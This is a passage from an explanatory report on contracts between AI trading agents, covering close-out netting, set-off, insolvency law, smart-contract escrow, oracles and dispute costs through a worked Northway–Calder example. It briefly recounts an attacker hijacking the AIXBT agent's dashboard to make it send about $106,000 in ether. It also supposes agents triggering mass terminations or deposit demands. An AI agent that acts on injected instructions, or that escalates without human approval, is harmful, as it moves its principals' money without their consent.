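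Programming agents to terminate after any default would be more dangerous. Suppose Northway's payment provider fails for three hours one evening and Northway misses payments to all 300 of its suppliers. If each supplier's software terminates after an hour, Northway loses its fuel, tyres and computing in one night although it has the money to pay for them. A broad cross-default clause would let suppliers that Northway had paid on time terminate too. Some suppliers would then lose Northway's vans and miss deliveries to their own customers, whose software might terminate in turn. Agents from the same vendor might all react at the same moment.

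Too few companies trade this way to know how likely such a chain is, but banking regulators guard against a similar danger. In the United States and the European Union, when the authorities take over a failing bank, its derivatives partners generally have to wait until the end of the next business day before they can terminate their contracts because of the takeover. That gives the authorities time to move the contracts to a healthy bank.

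A master agreement for AI agents could include the same delay. Agents could restrict credit or pause new orders by themselves, but only a notice from a named person could end existing deals, and it would take effect no earlier than the end of the next business day. If Northway cured the default before then, the notice would lapse, whereas under ISDA's rule it would stand. Cross-default should apply only when a lender has demanded early repayment of more than an agreed sum, so that one supplier's automatic response to an outage could not trigger another's.

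## Netting: reducing many debts to one

If Calder ends every transaction with Northway, the two companies will probably still owe each other money. Northway will have unpaid computing bills, Calder will have unpaid delivery bills, and each may have lost a booking that was worth something. Netting reduces these debts and losses to one sum that one company pays the other. Companies also net their bills while both are financially healthy, which is simpler.

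### Payment netting

If two banks trade under ISDA's form, and on the same day one owes the other $1 million under one transaction and is due $800,000 under a second, netting lets it settle both debts by paying $200,000. ISDA's form nets payments automatically only within a single transaction. To net across transactions, the parties have to opt in, either for all their transactions or only for some kinds. Northway and Calder need netting across all of theirs, because a $1.90 purchase involves only one payment, with nothing to net it against.

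Northway spends about $950,000 a month with Calder, which takes 500,000 payments if it pays for each order separately. Calder owes Northway about $30,000 a month for deliveries. With monthly netting, Northway would make one payment of about $920,000. With daily netting, it would make about thirty payments of about $30,700 each.

Netting saves little in fees. Based on Ling and colleagues' figures, an x402 payment costs about a quarter of a cent, so 500,000 payments a month would cost some $1,300. Netting does more to reduce failed payments. If one payment in a thousand fails, daily netting would cut failures from 500 a month to about one every three years.

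But each failure is then more serious. One missed daily payment would leave $30,700 overdue, just above the $30,000 at which Calder could start the process of ending everything. Netting every six hours would reduce each payment to about $7,700 and limit the credit Calder gives.

The agreement should define "same day" and "same currency." Agents trade around the clock, so it should name the hour at which each netting period ends. Northway's agent may pay in a dollar stablecoin while Calder pays from a bank account, so it should also specify which stablecoins count as dollars. A stablecoin should stop counting if it trades more than, say, 1% away from a dollar.

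ISDA advises developers to record each payment obligation, for tax and audit, before netting it. Separate records also help with disputes. If Northway disputes a $190 order, the software can leave that order out and settle the rest.

### Close-out netting, step by step

Close-out netting ends all transactions after a default and replaces them with one sum owed one way. Section 6 of ISDA's form sets out the process, which has seven steps. If Northway defaults, they are:

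1. An event of default occurs, and Northway has not put it right.
2. Calder sends a notice that names a termination date.
3. Once the notice takes effect, neither company has to make further payments or deliveries under the transactions it ends.
4. The termination date arrives.
5. Calder, as the innocent party, calculates the sum due in a single currency.
6. Calder sends Northway a statement that shows the calculation and who owes the money.
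7. Whoever owes the sum pays it that day. After a termination event, where nobody is at fault, the payer has two business days.

Northway and Calder should change the third step so that a van already on the road finishes its journey and Calder's debt for it goes into the calculation.

The formula in the fifth step is:

Sum due = replacement cost of the ended transactions + unpaid sums owed to the innocent party − unpaid sums owed by the innocent party

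The replacement cost is what Calder would lose by making the same deals with somebody else, and it is negative if Calder would gain. If the whole sum is negative, Calder has to pay Northway, even though Northway defaulted.

| Item | Effect on the sum due |
|---|---|
| Calder had booked vans for the winter, and other hauliers charge $20,000 more | +$20,000 |
| Northway had booked computing at an old price, and Calder can sell the same hours for $15,000 more | −$15,000 |
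| Northway's unpaid computing bills | +$60,000 |
| Calder's unpaid delivery bills | −$45,000 |
| Northway owes Calder | $20,000 |

Suppose Northway is insolvent and the law does not recognise netting. The liquidator, who collects what Northway is owed and shares it among its creditors, could demand $60,000 from Calder: $45,000 for deliveries and $15,000 for the value of the computing booking. Calder would have to pay in full, then join the other creditors with a claim for $80,000. ISDA calls this "cherry-picking", because the liquidator enforces the deals that favour the insolvent company and abandons the rest.

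If creditors recover 10 cents on the dollar and there is no netting, Calder pays $60,000 and gets back $8,000, so it is down $52,000. With netting, it pays nothing and gets $2,000 on its $20,000 claim, which leaves it $54,000 better off. In general, netting is worth the smaller of the two gross sums multiplied by the share that creditors lose, here $60,000 times 90%. It would not help Calder if Calder owed Northway nothing.

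### Pricing a service nobody else sells

A bank can replace an interest-rate swap by asking other banks for a price, but Calder may find nobody to sell it a van trip over the same mountain road on the same night. ISDA warns that the true replacement cost of an automated contract may be hard to establish at close-out.

Arguments over price can last for years. In 2009 a subsidiary of the bond insurer Assured Guaranty ended 28 credit derivatives with Lehman's London arm. It held an auction to find a replacement price, but nobody bid, so it made its own estimate and claimed about $21 million. Lehman's administrators claimed that the subsidiary owed Lehman hundreds of millions instead. A New York judge ruled for the insurer in 2023.

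Computing is only slightly easier to price than a van. In August, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, wrote in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that most prices come from private deals between two parties and vary dramatically by provider, region and type of contract. A public benchmark may develop. CME Group (2026) planned to launch futures in October on two indexes of the hourly cost of renting Nvidia's AI chips, but it would not have regulatory approval by then, according to Campbell's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*.

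Until there is a reliable index, the master agreement needs its own method. Calder could ask three other suppliers for quotes and use the middle one, or treat the replacement cost as zero if fewer than two reply. Deals due within the next day could always count as zero. The twelve-minute jobs running at any moment are worth some $270 in total, so pricing each one precisely would cost more than it saved. Calder should keep the quotes, because it does the calculation and stands to gain from a high figure.

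### Which deals the statutes protect

ISDA has spent decades persuading legislatures to protect close-out netting. By May 2026, its list of jurisdictions with netting statutes (ISDA, 2020) had more than seventy entries marked as adopted. Few of these laws would protect netting between a haulier and a computing company.

When one party to a swap or certain other financial contracts goes bankrupt, sections 560 and 561 of the US Bankruptcy Code (govinfo, *Title 11—Bankruptcy*) let the other party terminate the contracts and net the results without interference from the court. Section 561 extends this protection to a master agreement that covers several kinds of protected contract, but a party may terminate under the agreement only if the Code's special rules would let it terminate each contract separately. Northway and Calder therefore couldn't protect a million freight and computing orders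 by adding one interest-rate swap to their master agreement.

Other countries often start from ISDA's model law. ISDA's *2002 Model Netting Act* applies to financial contracts whose payments or deliveries have a market or exchange price. Its list includes derivatives on freight and bandwidth, and it lets a country's central bank add more types. If a master agreement also covers other contracts, the Act protects only those that qualify. A country may also limit who can use its netting law. Saudi Arabia's 2025 rules follow ISDA's newer model closely, but according to Finadium's *ISDA publishes Saudi Arabia netting opinion*, they apply only if the central bank supervises at least one party.

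American courts have sometimes extended the protection to contracts for physical supplies. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected a ruling that contracts to deliver natural gas to ordinary customers could not be protected swaps. In 2012 another treated a property manager's electricity contract as a protected forward contract, an agreement to buy a commodity at a later date. Calder could argue that computing hours booked months ahead are similar. In its request, the CFTC supported that argument by calling computing power a commodity, but weakened it by doubting that computing power is yet interchangeable, standardised or liquid enough for a derivatives market.

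| Deal between agents | Likely treatment if one company fails |
|---|---|
| Twelve minutes of processor time | Ordinary supply contract |
| Space on a van for a crate of drives | Ordinary supply contract |
| Computing hours booked for next month | Probably an ordinary supply contract, though Calder could argue for protection in the US |
| Diesel for delivery in three months | Possibly a protected forward contract in the US |
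| A cash bet on an index of freight or computing prices | Protected derivative |

Energy traders show that companies can net physical deals if a developed market and good legal opinions support them. In 2016 their credit association published a master netting agreement for physical and financial transactions, with opinions from the law firm Reed Smith that it was enforceable under English and US law, according to Mondaq's *Reed Smith Prepares Enforceability Opinion for IECA New Master Netting Agreement*. However, gas and power have published prices, unlike a van trip across a snowbound pass.

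### What set-off can save

For ordinary supply contracts, Calder must rely on set-off, the older right to deduct what someone owes you from what you owe them. Section 365(e) of the Bankruptcy Code bars most terminations based on a bankruptcy filing, so a trustee or Northway itself decides which contracts to keep. Section 553 preserves Calder's right to set off debts if both arose before the filing, but Calder needs the court's permission to use it.

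In the worked example, Calder can set off the $45,000 it owes for deliveries against the $60,000 that Northway owes for computing. If Northway abandons the van bookings, the law treats Calder's $20,000 claim as arising before the filing, so Calder can probably include it too. Calder cannot get out of the computing booking, and may have to supply the hours at the old price and give up the extra $15,000. It would then be $13,500 worse off than with close-out netting, but without set-off it would be $54,000 worse off. Set-off therefore works well for companies whose deals last minutes, since nearly all the money at stake is in unpaid bills.

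Even that $15,000 may be safe. A company that wants to keep a contract in bankruptcy must make good its past defaults under it. If a court accepts that the master agreement and all its orders are one contract, Northway would have to clear its unpaid bills to keep the cheap computing hours. But a court may decide that a large booking is a separate contract.

Set-off works only between the same two companies. When the drug maker Orexigen went bankrupt, the distributor McKesson owed it about $7 million, and Orexigen owed a McKesson subsidiary about $9 million. Their contract allowed set-off across the McKesson group, but a federal appeals court refused to permit it in 2021. If one Northway subsidiary earns the delivery fees and another owes the computing bills, Calder has the same problem. The annex of keys should therefore name the same Northway company as both buyer of computing and seller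 of freight.

In an English liquidation, set-off between mutual debts is automatic and can include debts not yet due. ISDA notes that netting is widely accepted in England without a special statute. It is harder to determine whether Calder can stop supplying there.

Section 14 of the UK's *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020* cancels any term that lets a supplier end a contract, or do "any other thing", because its customer has entered an insolvency procedure. DLA Piper's *UK Corporate Insolvency And Governance Act* (2020) reads "any other thing" as covering every contractual right that insolvency triggers, and gives the government's example of a change in payment terms. Pinsent Masons notes that the exclusions mainly concern financial services. Northway and Calder would get no exclusion for freight or computing.

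Three details in the section affect how the companies should draft their agreement:

- If Calder gains a right to terminate before the procedure begins but does not use it, it cannot use it during the procedure. Waiting a few days out of politeness could cost Calder the right.
- Calder cannot refuse new orders until Northway pays its old bills. A clause that already requires payment in advance from any customer more than $5,000 behind should survive if Northway fell behind before the procedure began, because late payment triggers it and not insolvency.
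- The ban protects the insolvent company as a customer. Calder may have to keep selling computing to Northway, but the section does not stop it from ending its own purchases of freight.

Calder can still leave if the insolvency practitioner agrees, or if a court finds that continuing would cause it hardship.

### Collateral, prepayment and paying sooner

Collateral, property that a debtor hands over or pledges as security, works less well in ordinary trade than in derivatives. In the United States, a derivatives trader can sell the collateral as soon as its partner defaults, while an ordinary creditor has to wait for the court. As Bolton and Oehmke (2015) explain in *Should Derivatives Be Privileged in Bankruptcy?*, ordinary creditors, unlike derivatives traders, also often have to return payments or collateral they received in the 90 days before a bankruptcy.

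That rule targets payments for old debts. If Calder noticed that Northway was in trouble and demanded a $60,000 deposit for bills already due, Calder might have to give the money back. Payment with each new order is much safer for Calder. But a large prepayment moves the risk to Northway, which would be an ordinary creditor if Calder failed while holding its money. The companies could keep the deposit in a trust account, or Northway could obtain a standby letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay Calder if Northway doesn't.

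Security also costs money. Suppose Northway has a 2% chance of failing in a year, and that Calder would then lose 90% of the $60,000 it is owed. Calder's expected loss is about $1,080 a year. If Northway borrows at 8%, a $60,000 deposit costs it $4,800 a year, more than four times the expected loss it prevents.

Northway could instead settle the net balance every hour. Calder's exposure would fall to an hour's purchases, about $1,300, and its expected loss to about $23 a year. At x402's network fees, some 730 payments a month would cost around $2. Paying sooner gives most of the protection of collateral and close-out netting at almost no cost, and software makes it practical. Hourly payment does not help a company that buys on credit because it is short of cash, as a haulier may be in a bad winter. For that company, the agreement needs a credit limit and a price for the credit.

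### Who pays for the protection

The $54,000 that netting saves Calder comes from Northway's other creditors, such as its fuel suppliers, drivers and bank, because the liquidator has that much less to share among them.

Bolton and Oehmke built the first formal model of derivatives' privileges in bankruptcy. In the model, a company borrows to make an investment with uncertain income, then buys a derivative that pays out when income is low. Giving the derivatives seller priority over lenders makes the derivative cheaper, but lenders then expect to lose more in a default and demand higher repayments. The company needs a larger derivative to cover those repayments, and the seller must set aside more collateral to back it, which cancels the saving. The company may also take bets in the derivatives market that leave its lenders with the losses.

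They found one case in which priority is efficient, when a seller deals with many companies whose troubles are mostly unrelated. The seller can use what it recovers from the companies that fail to help pay the others, so it needs less collateral.

The model is about derivatives, so it applies to freight and computing only by analogy, but it still gives legislators a reason not to extend netting's privileges to ordinary trade between AI agents. Set-off already covers most of what Calder needs. Priority is worthwhile when failures are unrelated, and if a faulty update from one vendor made fifty hauliers' agents overspend in the same week, the hauliers' failures would be related.

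### Stays, and mass terminations by agents

When Lehman failed, it had more than 900,000 derivative contracts, and its trading partners ended most of them within months. Regulators responded with stays, which now briefly delay termination when the authorities take over a failing bank. The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators adopted rules in 2017. SIFMA's *Application of QFC Stay Rules to Underwriting Agreements* (2018), from the securities industry's trade body, explains that they require the largest banking groups to write the delay into certain financial contracts. The rules also generally prevent partners from terminating because a different company in the group has failed. FIA (2019), the futures industry's trade body, notes that they apply to a very wide range of contracts.

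A stay delays netting but does not abolish it. When American authorities move a failed bank's contracts to a healthy bank, they must move all of its contracts with a given partner or none, so they can't cherry-pick either. The CFTC's *Margin Requirements for Uncleared Swaps for Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants* (2018) adjusted the definition of a netting agreement to fit the new stay rules.

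Northway and Calder could copy the rule on transfers. During the business day before a termination notice takes effect, Northway could transfer its open deals with Calder to another haulier that can perform them, but only if it transferred all of them.

In Bolton and Oehmke's model, a partner with priority may gain from demanding more collateral even when the demand pushes a company into bankruptcy. If all 300 of Northway's suppliers ran software that asked for a $30,000 deposit after the same late payment, Northway would need $9 million in one night. The master agreement should set a maximum deposit in advance and let the deposit rise only in steps, such as a quarter of the full amount each business day. Agents could request each step, but a named person at the supplier should have to approve any larger request.

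A supplier has good reason not to observe such limits alone. If Calder waits while 299 other suppliers demand deposits, Northway may have no cash left. Regulators dealt with this problem by imposing the same delay on every large banking group at once. Northway could offer all its suppliers the same terms, ideally through a protocol, and make each supplier's duty to wait conditional on most of the others having signed.

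## Contracts that code performs, and how they go wrong

Hourly payment keeps Calder's risk small on ordinary orders, but it doesn't suit a large booking. Suppose Northway does need 10,000 hours of computing over the next month, for $20,000. Northway risks losing its money if it pays in advance, while Calder risks working unpaid if Northway pays afterwards. A smart contract, a program that moves assets when coded conditions are met, can hold the money until Calder has done the work.

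### The $20,000 in escrow

Money that a third party holds until a condition comes true is in escrow. Here the third party is a program on a blockchain:

1. The companies fill in the program's settings: their own addresses, the price, a 30-day deadline and the public key of an oracle. An oracle reports outside facts to a smart contract, and this one is a monitoring firm that counts computing hours.
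2. Northway's agent sends $20,000 in a dollar stablecoin to the program's address. Nobody holds a key to that address, so the money can leave only as the code provides.
3. Calder sees the balance on the public ledger and starts work.
4. When the work is finished, the monitoring firm signs a report that Calder has supplied 10,000 hours.
5. The program checks the signature and sends the $20,000 to Calder, usually within seconds.
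6. If no valid report arrives within 30 days, the program returns the money to Northway.

If Northway borrows at 8%, locking up $20,000 for a month costs it about $133. That is reasonable for this booking, but escrow would be pointless for a twelve-minute job.

The program can check a signature, a balance and the time, but not whether a processor in Calder's data centre ran. It relies on the oracle to report that, so the escrow works as intended only if the report is accurate and the code matches the deal.

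### A false report

Suppose the monitoring firm reports 10,000 hours when Calder supplied only 4,000. The program pays Calder the full $20,000, which is $12,000 too much. Northway can claim the difference from Calder under the sale contract, but it no longer has the escrowed money as security. Its claim against the monitoring firm will depend on that firm's terms, which may cap damages at a small fee.

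An accurate price report from an oracle can do as much damage as a false one. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts on Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform that ran on smart contracts, to sell himself a large futures position in the platform's own token. He then bought the token on other exchanges until its price rose more than tenfold. The oracles reported the new price, the code revalued his position, and he borrowed about $110 million against it. The price soon collapsed, leaving the loan without enough collateral. Eisenberg returned $67 million in a settlement with the organisation that ran the platform, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

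Calder could exploit the monitoring firm in a similar way. If the firm counts the hours that Calder's machines are switched on, Calder will earn the full price even when they are idle. Payment should depend on something Northway can test, such as finished route calculations that its own software has checked.

The companies can also limit the loss from one bad report. If the program releases the money daily, each report affects about $667. They could also use three monitoring firms and accept the middle figure. If each firm were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were unrelated, at least two would be wrong about three times in 10,000. But errors are often related, and three firms reading the same faulty log from Calder would give the same wrong answer.

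### Code that departs from the written terms

Under Northway and Calder's written terms, Northway owes $2 for each hour it uses. The programmer writes code that multiplies $2 by the hours Northway has reserved. Northway uses 9,000 of its 10,000 reserved hours, so it owes $18,000, but the program pays $20,000.

The Law Commission of England and Wales concluded in *Smart Legal Contracts* (2021), its advice to the UK government, that existing law could deal with such conflicts without a new statute. The result depends on what the parties used the code for. If the code only performs a written contract, the written terms determine what each side owes, so Calder has received $2,000 too much. If the code itself contains some of the terms, a court has to interpret it, and the Commission suggested asking what the code would mean to a reasonable person who understands code. What the program did when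 it ran does not settle that question, because a bug can make it do something that no competent programmer would have expected from reading it.

That test would not help Northway if the only record of the price were a line of code that multiplied $2 by a figure labelled "hours reserved", because a reasonable programmer would read that as charging $2 for each hour reserved. The Commission therefore encouraged parties to agree whether the code or the written text takes priority.

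Mango Markets had no terms of service or other written contract. A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all the convictions in May 2025, partly because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district and had not proved a material false statement. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports the judge's reasoning that the platform had measured the collateral's actual value automatically, so Eisenberg had told it nothing untrue. The judge also found no evidence that pressing "borrow" created an obligation to repay, an argument that one written sentence defining a loan would have removed.

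The ruling does not make everything that code permits legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, without regard to Mango's rules. Prosecutors have appealed, arguing that the judge ignored critical evidence and read the law too narrowly. No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

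### A right to withhold payment that the code omits

The program can also pay Calder when Northway no longer has to. Suppose Calder owes Northway $8,000 in overdue delivery bills when the monitoring firm reports that the computing is complete. The master agreement lets Northway hold back an equal sum, but the program has no instruction about delivery bills and pays Calder $20,000. Calder files for bankruptcy the next day. Northway has to claim the $8,000 alongside the other creditors, and at 10 cents on the dollar it recovers $800. If the money had still been in escrow, Northway could probably have set off the $8,000 in full.

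Escrow works against netting because it sets money aside for one deal while the companies' other debts build up. The same problem would arise under section 2(a)(iii) of ISDA's master agreement, which lets a party suspend payment while the other is in default. According to ISDA, code that reproduced the clause would have to register the default, let the innocent party choose whether to suspend payment, add interest, and resume payment when the default ended.

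The program also has no instruction to obey a court order. If Northway went bankrupt with the $20,000 still in escrow, the program would pay Calder on the oracle's report even if the law required everyone to leave Northway's property alone. The court could then order Calder to give the money back.

### Pauses and overrides

Banks that disagree about a trade often stop paying until they have settled the dispute. ISDA points out that they can do this because somebody has to approve each payment, and that automation removes this chance to stop. Its guidelines suggest several ways to restore it, each of which Northway and Calder would have to define more precisely.

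Either party can stop automated payments while a dispute is open. If the program pays within seconds of the oracle's report, nobody has time to pause it, so it should hold each payment for 24 hours after the report. A freeze by Northway should cover only the sum in dispute. If it disputes 1,000 hours, Calder still gets $18,000.

Northway might pause every payment to keep its cash longer. Interest would barely discourage this, because two weeks at 8% on $20,000 comes to about $61. A fixed charge of 2% on any sum that Northway froze without good reason, up to $400 in this case, would discourage it more. The pause should also lapse after ten business days unless Northway has started the agreed dispute process.

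ISDA also raises the possibility of letting one party switch off the automation before a default, when it thinks the other is about to fail. This is riskier, because a rumour about Calder could stop its income and cause the failure. Northway should have to point to a fact listed in the agreement, such as an unpaid bill.

When a dispute ends, the paused program has to resume or start closing out the deal, and the result may require different terms. If an arbitrator sets the price at $17,300, code that can pay only $20,000 or nothing can't carry out the decision. The program needs a function that pays any split the companies or the arbitrator specifies.

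**Override.** ISDA doubts that anyone could code every possible outcome of a dispute, so it recommends a general procedure for exceptions. A common design gives one key to each company and a third to a neutral party, and moves the money when any two keyholders sign. Northway and Calder can then correct an obvious mistake without the third keyholder, but neither can take the money alone. The neutral keyholder could be an arbitrator or an online jury of token holders, which some escrow services offer.

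Code without an override can lock up money permanently. In November 2017 a user accidentally deleted shared code that hundreds of digital wallets depended on, apparently while experimenting with it. The wallets held more than 500,000 ether, then worth over $150 million. The owners still had their keys but could not withdraw the money, because the code needed to move it no longer existed.

ISDA suggests either a clause under which the natural-language contract prevails over the code, or having lawyers check that the code has the right legal effect. The clause doesn't reverse a payment, so the contract also needs a duty to repay. In the example of the 9,000 hours, it should require Calder to return the $2,000 within, say, three business days of notice.

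**Responsibility for data.** The parties should agree how to verify an oracle's reports, how to correct errors and who bears the loss from a false report. Calder should always refund payment for hours it did not supply. Northway and Calder could share any other loss from a false report equally, following their rule on mistakes, since they chose the monitoring firm together.

When the platform itself fails, ISDA suggests longer grace periods or payment by another route. If Northway pays Calder by bank transfer during an outage, the program must later refund the escrow to Northway, or Calder will be paid twice, for a total of $40,000.

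### The case for final code

People who favour final code would object that these clauses bring back the problem that escrow solved. Calder wanted to be sure it would be paid if it did the work. With a pause clause, it again depends on Northway's cooperation.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that AI agents have no reason to trust one another, because an agent cannot be sued or shamed. A smart contract can take the place of trust by serving as "the agreement, the escrow agent, and the court system" at once. In Xu's example, one agent hires another for a computation and deposits the payment. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it did the work, and the contract checks the proof and pays.

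Such a proof would be better than relying on the monitoring firm, because nobody would have to trust Calder or anyone else about the number of hours. But producing one usually takes far more computing than the job itself. It would also show only that a program ran correctly on certain inputs, and Northway might have supplied the wrong ones. Freight would still need an oracle, because a van's journey can't be proved mathematically.

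Xu's main premise also fails for Northway and Calder. Their agents cannot be sued, but the companies can, and the master agreement gives each company a claim against the other. Xu's argument is much stronger for strangers who trade a few cents at a time, because they would not sue over a loss even if they could.

| What happens | If the code is final | If the companies can pause and override it |
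|---|---|---|
| The oracle reports hours that Calder did not supply | Calder gets the money, and Northway has to claim it back | Northway freezes the disputed sum |
| Northway is short of cash and wants to delay | It cannot | It can delay for ten business days, at a price |
| A bug locks the money in | Both companies lose access to it | Two keyholders can move it |
| A thief steals one company's key | The thief cannot touch money already in escrow | The thief needs a second key, or a keyholder who can be tricked |
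| Calder stops paying its delivery bills | Northway has to pay Calder in full | Northway withholds what Calder owes it |

If the code's execution is final, Northway loses its protection against errors, but a pause makes Calder less certain of payment. The pause is worth having for a $20,000 booking between companies that deal daily, because an error could cost thousands of dollars and a delay costs about $61, but not for a $1.90 order.

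Finality is also dangerous when an AI agent controls a wallet directly. In March 2025 an attacker got into the dashboard of AIXBT, an AI agent that posts about crypto markets, and queued instructions that made it send roughly 55 ether, then worth about $106,000. The developers could change the keys and move to new servers, but they could not reverse the payment. A 24-hour delay on large transfers would have given them time to notice.

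### The DAO

The best-known test of treating code as the final authority on a contract came in 2016 with The DAO, an investment fund that existed as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. It raised about $150 million in ether from thousands of people. Its website stated that the code prevailed over any conflicting description of the fund.

The code was flawed because it sent ether to a withdrawing investor before reducing the investor's balance. On 17 June 2016 an attacker used a program that started another withdrawal each time the ether arrived, while the balance still showed the original sum. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million.

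The fund's own terms gave the attacker a plausible claim to the money, and an anonymous letter posted online in the attacker's name made that claim. No court ruled on it. The code held withdrawn ether in a separate account for about four weeks, and in that time Ethereum's developers wrote new software that moved the ether to a program from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the change on 20 July. A minority refused on principle and kept running the unaltered ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. Both blockchains still operate.

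So the people who had agreed that code was final overrode it when the loss was large enough. They could do so only because a delay in the code gave them time. Nobody will rewrite a blockchain to recover Northway's $20,000, so Northway has to arrange its own delay and override beforehand.

Defendants still argue that they did only what the code allowed, and courts have not settled how far that argument protects them. Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took $25 million from crypto trading bots by exploiting a flaw in the software the bots relied on. Their fraud trial ended with a hung jury in November 2025. According to DL News' *MEV bros point to Eisenberg acquittal in high-stakes hearing*, they then asked the judge to throw out the charges, citing Eisenberg's acquittal, while prosecutors sought a retrial. Companies can also agree in writing that transactions are final, as Quoine's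 users did when they accepted terms that made completed orders irreversible.

### Code that nobody controls

An escrow program with no override raises the question of whether anyone is responsible for it. An American appeals court answered that question in a sanctions case about Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that pool many users' cryptocurrency so outsiders cannot tell which deposit matches which withdrawal. In 2020, its developers gave up their power to change the main contracts, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. North Korean hackers used the service to launder stolen money. The US Treasury put it on the sanctions list in August 2022, and six users sued.

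In November 2024 the plaintiffs in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* won their appeal. Writing for the court, Willett (2024) held that the Treasury could block only property, and that code which nobody can own, change or remove is not property. He also found that the code was not a contract, because a contract needs two parties and here there was "no party with which to contract". The lower court had compared the code to a vending machine, but Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it.

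By the same reasoning, a program that somebody controls can help form a contract between its operator and its users. If Northway and Calder used an escrow service whose operator could change the code, they would probably have a contract with the operator and could sue it for a fault. If nobody controlled the code, they would have claims only against each other. The master agreement should provide that those claims survive anything the program does.

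The ruling still stands, although the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, as Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* describes. The users argued that their case should continue because the Treasury might sanction Tornado Cash again. A Texas court then barred similar sanctions on Tornado Cash, CoinGape reported. A Florida court had upheld the sanctions in 2023, but an appeals court vacated that judgment, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*.

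The code's developers are still in court. In 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, on a money-transmitting charge but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that his retrial was moved to 26 April 2027 and that his motion for acquittal is undecided.

Few business systems will resemble Tornado Cash. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* expects the ruling to have limited reach, because many blockchain projects keep some control over their code. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the ability to upgrade their code may bring it within the Treasury's sanctions powers. Northway and Calder should accept that risk, since both have to obey sanctions anyway.

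Even an escrow without an override may hold money that someone else can freeze. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can block any address from moving USDC, and it blocked Tornado Cash's addresses in 2022. The master agreement should treat a freeze by the issuer like an outage, so that Northway pays by another route and Calder cannot call the freeze a default.

### One text for people and machines

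A rule that the text prevails over the code settles conflicts after they happen. Programmers have also tried to prevent them. In the 1990s Ian Grigg, who designed digital payment systems, developed the Ricardian contract, a single document that people can read as a contract and software can read as data. The issuer signs the document, and every later transaction includes its fingerprint. The Legal Context Protocol's fingerprints work in much the same way.

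A Ricardian contract for the booking would state in ordinary sentences that Northway pays $2 for each hour it uses, with the price, the deadline and the monitoring firm's key in labelled fields. The escrow program would take its settings from those fields, so nobody could type a different price into the code. But the programmer could still write code that multiplies the price by the wrong number of hours.

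ISDA has worked on that gap by changing how lawyers write. Its 2023 definitions for derivatives on bitcoin and ether set out payment clauses as conditions that begin with IF and consequences that begin with THEN. McGonagle and Casey Fierro, in *Building Smart Contracts*, show how directly such clauses become code. For a forward contract, the sum due is:

Sum due = multiplier × (market price − agreed price) × currency conversion factor

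If two parties agreed on $60,000 per bitcoin for two bitcoin and the market price is $65,000 on the day, the seller owes 2 × $5,000 × 1, or $10,000. If the result is negative, the buyer pays instead. A lawyer can compare the clause with the program line by line.

The definitions treat outside events differently, in three steps. Somebody observes a fact, such as a new law, determines whether it meets the contract's definition, and then takes an action the contract allows, such as ending the trade. McGonagle and Casey Fierro think observation is the easiest step for software to perform, while the other two may need human discretion.

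Their prototype for the Ethereum blockchain stores a deal's details and a reference to the legal documents in one central program, and uses a small separate program to perform each clause. If the parties agree to replace a faulty settlement program halfway through a deal, they change one address in the central program and leave the rest as it is. Northway and Calder could correct the "hours reserved" error that way without moving the $20,000.

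In 2026 ISDA is extending the method to its largest market. *Common Domain Model* (2026), a presentation from FINOS, the foundation that hosts ISDA's shared data model, describes a free code library that covers 66% of the clauses in ISDA's 2021 definitions for interest-rate derivatives. It starts with the "reset", the calculation of the interest rate for each payment period. Separate steps adjust the dates, collect the published rates and combine them. In the presentation's example, daily rates such as 2.24%, 2.25% and 2.23% become one rate of 2.24%. Each step records its inputs and outputs, and the software can repeat a failed step without starting again. The presentation contrasts this with typical blockchain contracts, in which the code is the contract and is hard to amend.

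An interest-rate reset is an easy case because it consists of arithmetic on published figures, but Northway's escrow could follow the same pattern. In separate steps, the program would read the monitoring firm's report, calculate the price from the written formula, and check whether either company had sent a notice to pause or withhold. It would then wait 24 hours and pay. If the monitoring firm corrected its count during that time, the program would repeat the calculation and restart the 24-hour wait.

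## How disputes are decided

Pausing payment gives Northway and Calder time to argue over a $20,000 booking, but most of their disputes will be about a dollar or two. If 0.5% of their million monthly deals end in a dispute, and the disputed deals average $2, they will have 5,000 disputes a month, worth $10,000 in all. If each one takes $25 of a person's working time to decide, the total cost is $125,000 a month, or $12.50 for every dollar in dispute.

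### When a person is worth $25

Human review is worth its cost if it prevents mistakes that would cost more than the review. Suppose a simple rule that compares the two companies' records decides 10% of disputes wrongly, and a human reviewer decides 2% wrongly. Review then lowers the chance of a mistake by 8 percentage points, so if it costs $25, it is worthwhile only for disputes worth more than about $310 ($25 ÷ 0.08).

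Even that figure overstates the benefit of human review, because a wrong decision only moves money from one company to the other. Small mistakes also tend to cancel out. If each company were in the right half the time and they tossed a coin for all 5,000 disputes, the net error would typically be about $100 a month. Tossing a coin would still be a bad rule, because Calder could deliver nothing and keep half the money. The rule has to favour the company that performed, but occasional mistakes are acceptable.

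An average of $2 obscures the few large disputes, which need more care. Disputes that share a cause also need more care, because the mistakes all favour the same side and don't cancel out. If a faulty clock makes 3,000 of Calder's jobs look late, a rule that refunds late jobs will wrongly refund Northway 3,000 times. One person can find the fault and settle the whole batch. If that work costs $100, it is worthwhile for any batch worth more than $1,250.

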